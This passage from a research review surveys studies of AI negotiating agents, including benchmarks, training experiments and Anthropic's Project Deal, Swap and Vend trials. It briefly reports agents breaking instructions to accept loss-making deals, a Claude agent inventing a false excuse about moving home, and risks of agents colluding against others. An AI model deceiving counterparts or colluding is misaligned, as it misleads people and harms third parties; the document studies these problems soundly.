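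The best quantity equals average demand, because each unsold unit loses 30 and each missed sale forgoes 30 in profit. That quantity gives a surplus of about 2,160 when demand is high and 960 when it is low. The prompts also included each side's discount factor, between 0.4 and 0.9 per round, so both agents knew how much delay would reduce the value of a deal.

Liang and Xu had each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain with a copy of itself 240 times. They compared the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays a best reply given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other's offers.

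| | Agreements | Rounds | Surplus before delay | Surplus after delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All nine models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

(Surplus is a percentage of what the parties would gain by agreeing on the best quantity at once.)

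An agreement rate counts a deal in round 10 the same as a deal in round 1. Suppose both sides have a discount factor of 0.7 and agree on the ideal contract in round 3. The agreement rate and the surplus before delay are both perfect, but the contract is worth only 49% of its round 1 value.

Accounting for delay also changes how the models rank. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, and Google's older Gemini-2.5-Flash both obtained 98.7% of the surplus before losses from delay were deducted. Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds, the most of any model, and kept only 50.8% after the deduction, the least of any model. Gemini-2.5-Flash took 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%, the most of any model.

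Liang and Xu call the discounted figure a stress test. These losses do not predict what a firm would lose, because two programs can exchange offers in seconds, and three rounds cost a firm almost nothing unless a manager has to approve each one. Still, the agents waited even though their prompts described waiting as expensive.

Liang and Xu trace the delay partly to sellers' opening offers, but these cannot be the main cause, because negotiations took about as long when the buyer opened (2.97 rounds) as when the seller did (2.99). Buyers that opened asked for about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low, close to the best quantities. Sellers that opened proposed about 60 on average, midway between the two, which suits neither kind of buyer.

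The models also bluffed more often when they had an opportunity, but not when bluffing was most likely to be profitable. A buyer with high demand can pose as one with low demand to get a lower price. Suppose the parties always divide the surplus in the same proportion. A buyer that bluffs gets only 40 units, but it sells all of them and pays a price based on a surplus of 960 instead of 2,160. This is profitable only if the buyer's share is below about 20%, which is likely when the buyer is much less patient than the seller. High-demand buyers bluffed more often than low-demand ones, but least often when they were impatient.

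Patience affected how the models divided the surplus, though less than theory predicts. When the discount factors were 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the buyer received 40% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. When these values were reversed, the buyer received 71%, compared with a predicted 91%. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. But the factors they varied explain only about 15% of the total variation, so most of the difference between negotiations had other causes.

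A high agreement rate can also include deals that an agent should have rejected. Both agents had instructions to reject any contract with a negative expected profit. The flagship models always complied, but OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini produced such a contract in 36% of negotiations and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B in 20%. These were the only two models tested that do not reason at length before answering. In most cases the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. To spot a loss, a buyer has to estimate its sales, whereas a seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs. A simple program could do either calculation before an agent signs.

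### Separating offers from talk

A conversation is hard to score if the scorer cannot tell what the parties have offered. At the depot, B's agent might write that it could perhaps live with S4 if things were different in August. A scorer would have to guess whether this was an offer, a hint or small talk.

Bergemann and colleagues give each agent separate commands for making an offer, answering one and sending a message. Only offers and answers can bind the agent. A program can therefore record every offer and calculate each side's gain exactly, while the agents can still persuade and bluff in ordinary language.

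Five models used this system to bargain over the prices of consumer goods. The seller posted a price, the buyer replied, and they could continue for up to ten rounds. Each model bargained with every other model, as both buyer and seller, and with a copy of itself. All pairings used the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 400 of the items, the buyer's reservation price was above the seller's, so a deal could benefit both sides. For the other 200, any deal would lose money for at least one side.

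| Model | Average share as buyer | Average share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

(Shares of the surplus where a worthwhile deal existed, counting failed talks as 0.)

OpenAI's o3 took the largest share of the surplus in both roles and had the highest deal rates, 98.0% as buyer and 95.6% as seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than they did. Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest as a buyer. It got the worst terms and failed to reach a deal most often, in 13.6% of cases.

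Under the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, private values make some worthwhile trades fail when each party plays its best strategy. Agents that concede more than they need to can complete more trades, so this many agreements need not contradict the theorem.

Bergemann and colleagues conclude that an ambitious opening followed by measured concessions works best. Their evidence is a comparison of five models that also differ in many other ways. The prompt advised every agent to open aggressively and slow its concessions, so o3 may have done well partly because it followed this advice more fully.

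In negotiations over the 200 items without a worthwhile deal, GPT-4.1 sold below its own reservation price 11.5% of the time when o3 was the buyer, and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so 9.5% of the time. Sellers rarely did this against the other buyers. Counting these deals as successes would reward a model for getting its opponent to break instructions, although a principal might welcome an agent that can talk a weaker one into a loss.

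### What training changed

Bergemann and colleagues also used the system to train two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The models first learned to imitate negotiations in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, bargained with itself. They then bargained with GPT-4.1 and learned from rewards.

Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in the deals they made, but usually reduced the number of deals they reached. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, the larger model reached a deal in 97.3% of cases before training, 49.3% after imitation and 99.0% after reinforcement learning. Its share of the surplus in completed deals was 39.4% before training and 40.2% after reinforcement learning.

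Before training, the smaller model sold at a loss to o3-mini, an opponent not used in its training, in 4% of negotiations where no worthwhile deal existed. The rate fell to 0.25% after imitation training, then rose to 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to the reward. An agent could earn up to 1.5 points for using the commands correctly and bargaining consistently, plus its share of the surplus, between 0 and 1. Walking away and making a deal at a loss both added nothing, so the agent had no reason to prefer walking away to a loss-making deal. Any profitable deal, however small, scored better than walking away.

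This explanation fits the larger model's results as a seller. After imitation, it averaged at most about 34% of the surplus, counting failed talks, which was less than the 38% it got before any training. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 40%, so the lower share in each deal was worth accepting. The smaller model's results as a buyer are harder to explain. After imitation, it reached more deals with GPT-4.1 than before and got 40.8% of the surplus in them, or about 28% counting failed talks. After reinforcement learning, it got only 20.4% in completed deals, so its overall average must have fallen however many deals it made. The reward for surplus would have favoured the earlier behaviour, which suggests that something else in the training also went wrong.

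Before training, both models did much worse on cheap items, where the gap between the reservation prices was small. When buying from o3-mini, the smaller model got 1.8% of the surplus on the cheapest fifth of items. After imitation it got 31.5%, even though it had not trained against o3-mini. It had apparently learned a general skill, scaling its offers to the value of the item. Bergemann and colleagues suggest penalising loss-making deals directly and training against a variety of opponents.

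### A counterpart with known rules

When one model bargains with another, a good result may reflect a weak opponent. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test that replaces the opponent with a program. The program has a reservation price, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance, all hidden from the tested model. Fixed formulas determine its offers and when it accepts or leaves. A language model only puts these decisions into words, so every tested model faces the same behaviour.

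Thirteen models each negotiated over a single price 1,800 times. In a third of these negotiations, no worthwhile deal existed. The researchers measured how often each model agreed when it should and when it shouldn't, how much of the surplus it got, how accurately it guessed the program's hidden traits, and whether it broke any rules.

| Agent | Deals, where one was possible | Share of surplus in deals | Share including failures |
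|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |

The fixed rule gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its reservation price with each offer. It reached a deal as often as the best language model but got much less from each deal, so a deal rate near 100% is weak evidence of skill. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.AI, got the best terms, but in 1.3% of negotiations it broke a rule, for example by offering a price beyond its limit. Only one model ever agreed to a deal when no worthwhile deal existed, and it did so rarely.

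All 13 models did worse, by 1 to 6 percentage points of surplus, when the program's messages honestly signalled its stance than when they gave no sign of it. The difference was statistically clear for nine models. The messages never changed what the program offered, so a model that ignored them should have done about equally well in both conditions. Zhang and colleagues infer that friendly messages led models to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining. This may result from training models to be agreeable in conversation, although the experiment did not test that.

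The models also learned little about their opponent during a negotiation. They reported estimates of its hidden traits in every round, but no frontier model's estimates became more accurate overall across ten rounds.

To find out whether poor guesses explained the lost surplus, the researchers gave models better information. They compared each model with the best possible policy against the program, which they could calculate from the program's rules. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for the hidden traits closed only 1% of the gap between its result and that policy's. Giving it the actual traits closed the whole gap, so it could use known traits but made little use of correct probabilities. GPT-4o-mini did hardly any better even when given the traits, so its weakness was in choosing offers.

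The results from the single-price test held in two more realistic versions. When the researchers used price histories of Amazon products, the models finished in nearly the same order. The researchers also had models act as merchants with costs to cover. Over the same 192 negotiations, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best fixed rule. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of the negotiations, yet about a third of the deals it made lost money.

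### Scoring by preference instead of payoff

All these tests are based on the assumption that a principal wants the best price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on people's judgements of which negotiations had gone better. Its benchmark, AgoraBench, places buyers in nine market settings, including a monopoly, payment by instalments, a seller with a bad reputation, and a choice between several products.

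They score a buyer with a weighted sum of three quantities:

1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR.

Consumer surplus (CS) is how far the price falls below the most the buyer would pay, divided by the difference between that maximum and the seller's cost. Negotiation power (NP) is calculated the same way, but with the seller's first asking price in place of the buyer's maximum. Acquisition ratio (AR) is a language model's estimate, based on the descriptions, of how similar the product is to the one the buyer wanted.

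Suppose a buyer would pay up to 500 for a camera that cost the seller 350, and the seller first asks for 550. If the buyer gets the camera for 450, CS is 0.33, NP is 0.5 and AR is 1, for a score of 1.88. If it instead buys a different camera for 430, with the same cost, asking price and maximum, and the similarity is 0.7, the score is 1.78. The first purchase therefore scores higher, although it would score lower if the payoff were based only on price.

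Oh and colleagues chose the weights to match the judgements of 180 people, who compared pairs of negotiations between language models and picked the better one in each. People evidently cared about more than the price, since the combined score predicted their choices with an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect).

The comparison doesn't show that the combined score measures what a principal would want. The people judged purchases they were not making, and their preferences might differ for goods they had to pay for and use. The score also counts a low price twice, through CS and NP, and gives the seller's interests no weight. Payoff scoring, by contrast, is exact, but it measures only what the researcher chose to include in the payoff.

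AgoraBench also exposed behaviour that would look strange in a person. In one negotiation, GPT-4o-mini offered $480 as a buyer, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, then returned to $480 and agreed. The reversal gained it nothing and made its earlier offers less credible. The opening offer also influenced some models. As a buyer, Gemini-1.5-Pro paid $445 on average when the seller opened at $550, $432 when the seller opened at $520, and $423 when it made the first offer itself. Gemini-1.5-Flash, however, paid slightly more when it made the first offer.

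Oh and colleagues then included the scoring formula in the buyer's prompt. Buyers began to estimate the seller's cost and calculate what each price would be worth, instead of just resolving to push harder. For five older models buying a single product, the average score rose from 1.16 to 1.58. For six newer ones, it rose from 1.58 to 1.75, while their deal rate hardly changed. The gains are partly circular, since the buyers were aiming at the same formula the researchers used to grade them. The two groups also faced different sellers, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that newer models need the help less.

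### Many parties and binding steps

Negotiations between many parties often consist of a series of small deals. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents games in which each deal binds the parties immediately and limits what they can do later. The paper tests planning and learning algorithms instead of language models, so its results concern the difficulty of the problem itself.

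Suppose three firms want a new access road, and each must pay for one section. Once two have committed, the third can demand a favour in return for paying for its section, because the others cannot withdraw and the road is useless without all three sections. An agent therefore has to consider whom to deal with first and what a partial agreement is worth.

In most of the games, ten players had 15 goals between them, and each player could value a goal positively or negatively. On each turn, one player proposed a set of commitments to a partner, who accepted or refused. Players could never withdraw commitments and received their payoffs only at the end. Some goals paid in proportion to the commitments made, while others, like the road, paid nothing until they were complete. All players knew each other's preferences.

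Benac and colleagues compared three ways of valuing a half-finished agreement. In the first, the player counts what it would receive if the game ended immediately. In the second, the player assumes that goals it likes will be achieved anyway, so it mainly tries to avoid harm. In the third, the player assumes that others will carry out harmful plans whenever this is credible, so it hurries to secure whatever gains it can. The table shows results for games in which the players' interests were strongly opposed.

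| Goals in the game | Counts current payoff | Assumes gains will come anyway | Assumes harm will come anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad in balance | +14 | −14 | −34 |
| Mostly bad | +6 | +12 | −186 |
| Mostly bad, with traps | −13 | +12 | −197 |
| Mostly good | +47 | −261 | +54 |

(Change in the players' combined payoff compared with no negotiation. A trap is a deal that looks attractive but leads to large losses later.)

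Each of the three methods was best in at least one kind of game. Counting the current payoff was never far behind the best method, and its worst result was a loss of 13, while the other two sometimes caused enormous losses. A designer who did not know what kind of game to expect would have good reason to choose this method. It also did best in three of the four kinds of game when the players' interests were more closely aligned.

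Negotiation could leave the players worse off than acting alone because they made permanent commitments in the hope of later deals that never came. Two reinforcement learning methods also did about 45 points worse than no negotiation in games where good and bad were in balance. Because they learned only from the final payoffs, they had little information about which of many earlier deals had been mistakes.

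The benchmark's "real" negotiations come from a training exercise in which people represented countries at a mock climate conference. A language model converted their position papers into five large games. On average, the method that assumed harm gained 27 points, the one that counted current payoff gained 19, and the one that assumed gains lost 83. With only five games, the difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. The results also depend on the papers, which don't state real governments' positions, and on how faithfully the language model turned them into goals and values.

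### How far the results carry

Testing a model against a copy of itself can misrepresent its skill. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself in the supply-chain game, the buyer got 91% of the surplus, which made the model look like a strong buyer. When Liang and Xu paired the flagship models with one another, Qwen3-Max got 61% when buying from Google's Gemini-3-Pro and only 21% when selling to it. Much of its apparent strength as a buyer had come from its weakness as a seller. A firm choosing an agent therefore needs results against the models its partners use.

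The prompt and the communication channel also affect outcomes. When Liang and Xu removed messages and allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51% in bargaining between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, but outcomes for some of Google's models shifted towards the seller. Removing conversation therefore changed the comparison between models rather than only reducing noise in it. A principal can also tell its agent to act more patient than the principal is. Liang and Xu found that choosing the right level of patience could raise the principal's payoff, but the best level varied by role and model.

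The stakes in these tests are artificial. Nobody paid the prices the agents agreed on, most tests covered a single deal, and a party that walked away usually got nothing. Real firms have other suppliers, long relationships and staff who check contracts. Liang and Xu left out such checks to see the models' own mistakes, so their rates of loss-making deals overstate the danger for a firm that uses these checks.

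The newest models in these studies, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, date from the first half of 2026, and their developers have since released more capable ones. The strongest model that Bergemann and colleagues tested was o3, from 2025. Loss-making deals were already rare among the stronger models, so this fault may matter less with newer systems. Slow agreement may not improve, since flagship models took more rounds than weaker ones. Newer models also do not always bargain better. On TERMS-Bench, GPT-5.5 got more of the surplus than GPT-5.4 (61% against 53%), but Claude Opus 4.7 got less than Claude Opus 4.6 (66% against 69%).

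## Trials in which agents dealt for real people

In laboratory tests, researchers tell each agent exactly what its side wants, and the deals have no real consequences. An agent that works for a real person must first find out what that person wants. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run two detailed trials of this kind, both with its own employees.

### A market run by agents

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a prompt for that person's agent. Each person had a budget of $100, which the company paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus their earnings and minus their spending.

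The agents traded in a channel on Slack, an office messaging service. The system called on them at random, and each could advertise an item, make an offer for someone else's, or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language, with no fixed protocol, and couldn't consult their principals. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The participants then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

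The agents haggled in a fairly conventional way. In one deal, the seller's agent asked $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike. The buyer's agent, whose principal had told it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, pointed out that the tyres and latch needed work and offered $55. The seller's agent suggested $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

### Isolating the effect of the model

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people, belongings and instructions. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants could watch one market of each kind, but they didn't know how the two differed or which would determine the real trades. After they answered a survey, Anthropic told them that they would exchange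 goods according to the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets.

Anthropic assigned the models at random, so people with better things to sell could not also choose the better model. It also compared each participant's deals across the two mixed markets, so differences between participants in belongings, price limits and instructions cancel out. For prices, it compared sales of the same item.

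| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

(*p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.)

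Two extra deals is a large difference, because the average person took part in fewer than six per market. The price effects are about an eighth of the average price, which was $20.05. Some individual gaps were much wider. In another copy of the market, a Haiku agent sold the folding bike to the same buyer for $38. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer bargained the price down to $35.

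The price estimates are less reliable than the estimate for the number of deals, because people were randomly assigned a model but the deals that went through were not a random selection. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus agents may have got better prices partly by finding keen buyers rather than by haggling. It also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers, compared with $18.63 from Opus buyers. This gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably because the two averages cover different goods.

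Most of the Opus users' gains on price were other people's losses. When two people would trade anyway, a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Anthropic's estimates imply that if both sides moved from Haiku to Opus, the price would change by only about 23 cents. The extra deals may also have come partly at other people's expense, since the agents were competing for the same goods. The all-Opus market that counted produced 186 deals, while the other three markets, two of which included Haiku agents, averaged about 199. If the stronger model costs more, choosing a model could therefore resemble a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person does better by paying for it but everyone ends up roughly where they started. That would change if stronger agents also found better matches between people and goods, which can't be determined from prices alone.

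### Losses that people didn't notice

People with weaker agents seemed no less satisfied. Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06, both almost exactly at the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku.

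The evidence is a little weaker than The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* suggests when it reports that the people who got worse deals didn't notice at all. With only 28 people, at least 20 had to prefer the same model for the result to be statistically significant, so a moderate preference for Opus could easily have been missed. The fairness averages could also hide some dissatisfaction. If the scale ran from favoring the buyer to favoring the seller, the ratings of a Haiku user who sold too cheaply and paid too much would have cancelled out.

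People may also have noticed the difference and not cared. They saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, so anyone whose ruby sold for $65 in one market and $35 in another could have spotted it. But half the items sold for $12 or less, and a couple of dollars might not matter much between colleagues. In ordinary commerce, people would have even less chance of noticing, because they would see only the deal their own agent made. The stakes could also be far higher. Someone whose weak agent lost them an eighth of the price of a car would care, but might have no way of knowing about the loss.

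Participants were favourable overall, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, and 17 of the 69 did not finish the survey.

In this kind of trial, unlike in laboratory tests, researchers don't know what each item was really worth to each person, so they can't calculate how much of the surplus the agents captured or how many worthwhile deals they missed. More deals don't necessarily mean better results either. For example, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

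### What instructions changed

Some participants wanted their agents to be friendly, and one asked that his coworkers not think of him as a haggler. Others wanted their agents to start with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews to identify people who had asked for aggressive bargaining, and found no statistically significant benefit from it. Their goods sold for about $6 more than other people's, but their initial asking prices were also about $26 higher. After adjusting for that, the difference was around $1, which chance could explain. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more than others, which chance could also explain.

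This part of the experiment is much weaker than the comparison of models because people chose their own instructions. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) did find that prompting affected agents' performance. Project Deal had only 782 deals across its four markets, while researchers in the MIT competition could measure the effect of warm prompts over tens of thousands of negotiations.

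Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested instructions more carefully. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for something better. According to the Swedish news report *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Realtid), 201 people took part. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to try to get everyone a book they liked. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, so that it could change one thing while keeping the people and books the same.

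The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus produced a gain six times as large. Both trials therefore suggest that the model matters more than the instructions. Both also used models from a single developer in a friendly market. Ruthlessness might help more against agents that give in easily, or less against strangers who can refuse to deal again.

### Knowing what the principal wants

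Participants in Project Swap also ranked ten books, and Anthropic used these rankings to check how well each agent understood its principal. Agents and their principals preferred the same book in 61% of the 45 possible pairs of books, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good after so short a chat, and perhaps it is, but agents still got about 18 of the 45 pairs wrong.

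The agents traded well given what they believed. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their principals. Suppose one person brings a thriller and another a biography, and both agents wrongly believe that their principals would prefer the other person's book. Even better negotiators with those beliefs would agree to swap in their first exchange, without bluffing, and both people would go home with a book they like less than the one they brought.

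If the ranked pairs were typical of the choices on the trading floor, about four in ten swaps that an agent counted as an improvement would have left its principal worse off. The true figure was probably lower, since an agent is less likely to be wrong about two books that it ranks far apart. The problem also affects the comparison of models because, according to Loupia (2026) in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, the gains of 0.02 and 0.12 were based on Claude's ranking of the books. This is a sensible way to measure bargaining skill separately from knowledge, but it means that an agent could score well by obtaining a book that its principal didn't want.

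Most research on negotiating agents leaves this problem out, since the researchers supply the preferences. Even MiCRO depends on a correct ranking of the possible deals. Dafoe and colleagues' distinction between vertical and horizontal coordination is useful here because a vertical failure, between principal and agent, can easily look like a failure to bargain.

The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask more questions. The man with two snowboards could have avoided the second one by answering a single question, but the rules of Project Deal didn't allow his agent to come back to him. Answering questions also takes some of the effort that the agent was supposed to save. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, who analyse AI agents as participants in consumer markets, treat the basic choice facing users as one of accepting somewhat worse decisions in return for less work. A five-minute interview may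 be too long for a $12 purchase, while an hour would be reasonable for a job offer.

An agent could also learn from its principal's messages and past purchases, though the principal would give up some privacy. Even this might not be enough if people don't know what they want until they see the options. Someone may honestly tell an interviewer that they would never pay more than $50 for a bike, then happily pay $65 for one that folds. An agent can recognise such cases only if it treats the stated limit as a guess, but then it might overrule a principal who meant it.

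### People as counterparts, and companies as principals

In both trials, agents bargained only with other Claude agents, and nobody was trying very hard to exploit anyone. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a modified Claude model instead dealt directly with employees while running a small shop in the company's lunchroom. It lost money, partly because employees goaded it into selling them goods, notably tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic reports that it also missed easy profits, such as when it failed to take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online.

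These failures happened with an earlier model, and employees who enjoy tricking an AI system are not typical customers. The agents in Project Deal faced counterparts that wanted an ordinary trade, while the shopkeeper faced people who had learned that persistence could get them a discount. Still, a seller's agent deployed on the open internet would meet both kinds of counterpart.

Large companies have reason to use agents because they buy from thousands of suppliers and their staff don't have time to bargain with all of them. Artificial Lawyer's *Anthropic’s Project Deal* (2026) mentions the startup Pactum as a forerunner. Pactum worked on such negotiations with early language-processing software, and the retailer Walmart has used its system with suppliers. Unlike trades in an office market, these negotiations have commercial stakes and are not between colleagues.

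The savings that a company or its vendor reports from a negotiating agent are hard to interpret without a comparison group. If nobody had previously bargained with a supplier, any discount looks like a success, even if a person would have got twice as much. A discount also doesn't show whether the negotiation created value or only shifted it from the supplier. Suppose a retailer gets 0.7% off a $10,000 invoice in return for paying a month early. Paying early costs the retailer $40 in interest but saves the supplier $100, because the supplier borrows at a higher rate. The $70 discount therefore leaves each $30 better off. If the retailer had demanded $70 off and offered nothing in return, it would have reported the same saving, all of it at the supplier's expense. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need data from both sides, and ideally would assign suppliers at random to the agent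 or a person.

Law360's *AI Agents To Negotiate Contracts Soon, Execs Predict* describes a survey in which nearly nine in ten business leaders expected agents to be leading contract negotiations by 2028. Their answers indicate interest in the technology, but can't fill the gap in evidence about how well it works.

### What an agent owes each side

People who hire a lawyer or a broker can rely on rules about how they must behave. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that no equivalent legal framework existed for AI models that make deals for people. Six months later, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026) reported that the company was consulting law firms. The article describes plans under discussion for agents that might haggle over prices, settle disputes with customer service or negotiate a salary. It relies on unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's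 thinking, and the company declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*.

Anthropic reportedly wanted to know how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome. Lawyers are a useful model because they have duties to both sides. In the United States, a lawyer may keep a client's reservation value secret and may understate what the client would accept, but must not knowingly lie to the other side about important facts. An agent could follow a similar rule, but only if it can avoid inventing facts by accident. In Project Deal, a Claude agent excused a late reply by writing that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that it was playing the role of a person online. The invention did no harm in a conversation about borrowing a dog for the day, but a similar one about a used car's service history could cost the buyer a lot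 of money.

According to Realtid, the company was also considering how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Another idea was a document, signed by the user, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, much like a power of attorney. This would help a seller to know that a buyer's agent has authority to buy, but it would also create problems that are easy to predict from bargaining theory. If the document allows the agent to pay up to $500, the seller should not see that limit. If it forbids the agent to accept less than a certain share, showing it to the other side turns that minimum into a commitment. At the depot, A could sign a document that forbids its agent to accept anything worse than S5, and B could sign one that requires its agent to insist on S2.

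Fairness to the other side can conflict with loyalty to the principal. According to Loupia, the cooperative agents in Project Swap accepted a book that they ranked lower about twice as often as the ruthless ones. This isn't disloyal if the principal wants it. The participant who didn't want his coworkers to think him a haggler would presumably have approved, since he valued his reputation at work more than a few dollars. But if the developer makes agents cooperative by default, principals bear the losses from a policy they never chose. The average loss in Project Swap was tiny, which makes a cooperative default easier to defend there. The default would need a separate defence in a salary negotiation, where the employer's agent might not cooperate in return.

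Anthropic's researchers compared agents with human intermediaries in their report on Project Swap. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The test of understanding seems more useful than the certificate, given what limited the book market. It would also take little effort, since a developer could compare an agent's ranking with its client's before any bargaining started.

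A licence would set a minimum standard, but some agents would still bargain better than others. Vaccaro, who led the study of the MIT competition, told the Financial Times that capable models could give expertise to people who have never been able to afford a representative. She added that gaps in bargaining power could instead grow if the strongest agents went mainly to those with the most resources. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, also warn that markets of AI agents could increase inequality, and consider auctions as a fairer way of allocating resources. Some auctions make bargaining skill less important. If the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, each agent does best by bidding what the item is worth to its principal. A weak model can do this as easily as a strong one, provided it knows what the item is worth.

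Two agents can also serve their principals well at the expense of other people, for example if rival sellers' agents keep prices high. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether someone harmed by the combined actions of many agents could reach anyone with the authority to put it right. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Project Deal could not test this, because one company supplied the agents, ran the market and employed everyone in it.

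## Open problems for cooperative AI

### What the research agendas ask for

In a 2020 research agenda, Dafoe and colleagues gave joint gains as the reason to study how AI agents bargain. They were interested in gains of every size, from small ones in merging traffic to large ones in preparing for pandemics. They wanted precise protocols, algorithms that agents can run in a reasonable time, and a better understanding of which rules lead to high joint welfare.

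Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for ways to prevent conflict between AI systems powerful enough to change the long-run course of civilisation. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where Clifton worked, aims to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, including suffering that agents inflict deliberately. It considers making AI systems more cooperative one of the most promising ways to do this.

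Clifton's agenda borrows from the study of war. In a comment on the version that the Effective Altruism Foundation posted, Clifton explains that two states may fight even if both know everything and could divide what they are fighting over. A state that expects to become weaker relative to its rival may prefer to fight while it still can, because the rival cannot bind itself to today's terms once it is stronger. AI systems whose abilities change quickly could face the same problem.

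In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of failure. Miscoordination occurs between agents with the same goal, conflict occurs between agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation that other people have reason not to want. They define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is not Pareto-efficient, which includes overfishing as well as war. In one test they describe, 15 language models had to share a fishery, a pasture and the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

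Hammond and colleagues argue that general progress in AI may not prevent bargaining failures, because many of them come from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of ability. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem supports this, since it applies even to perfectly rational traders.

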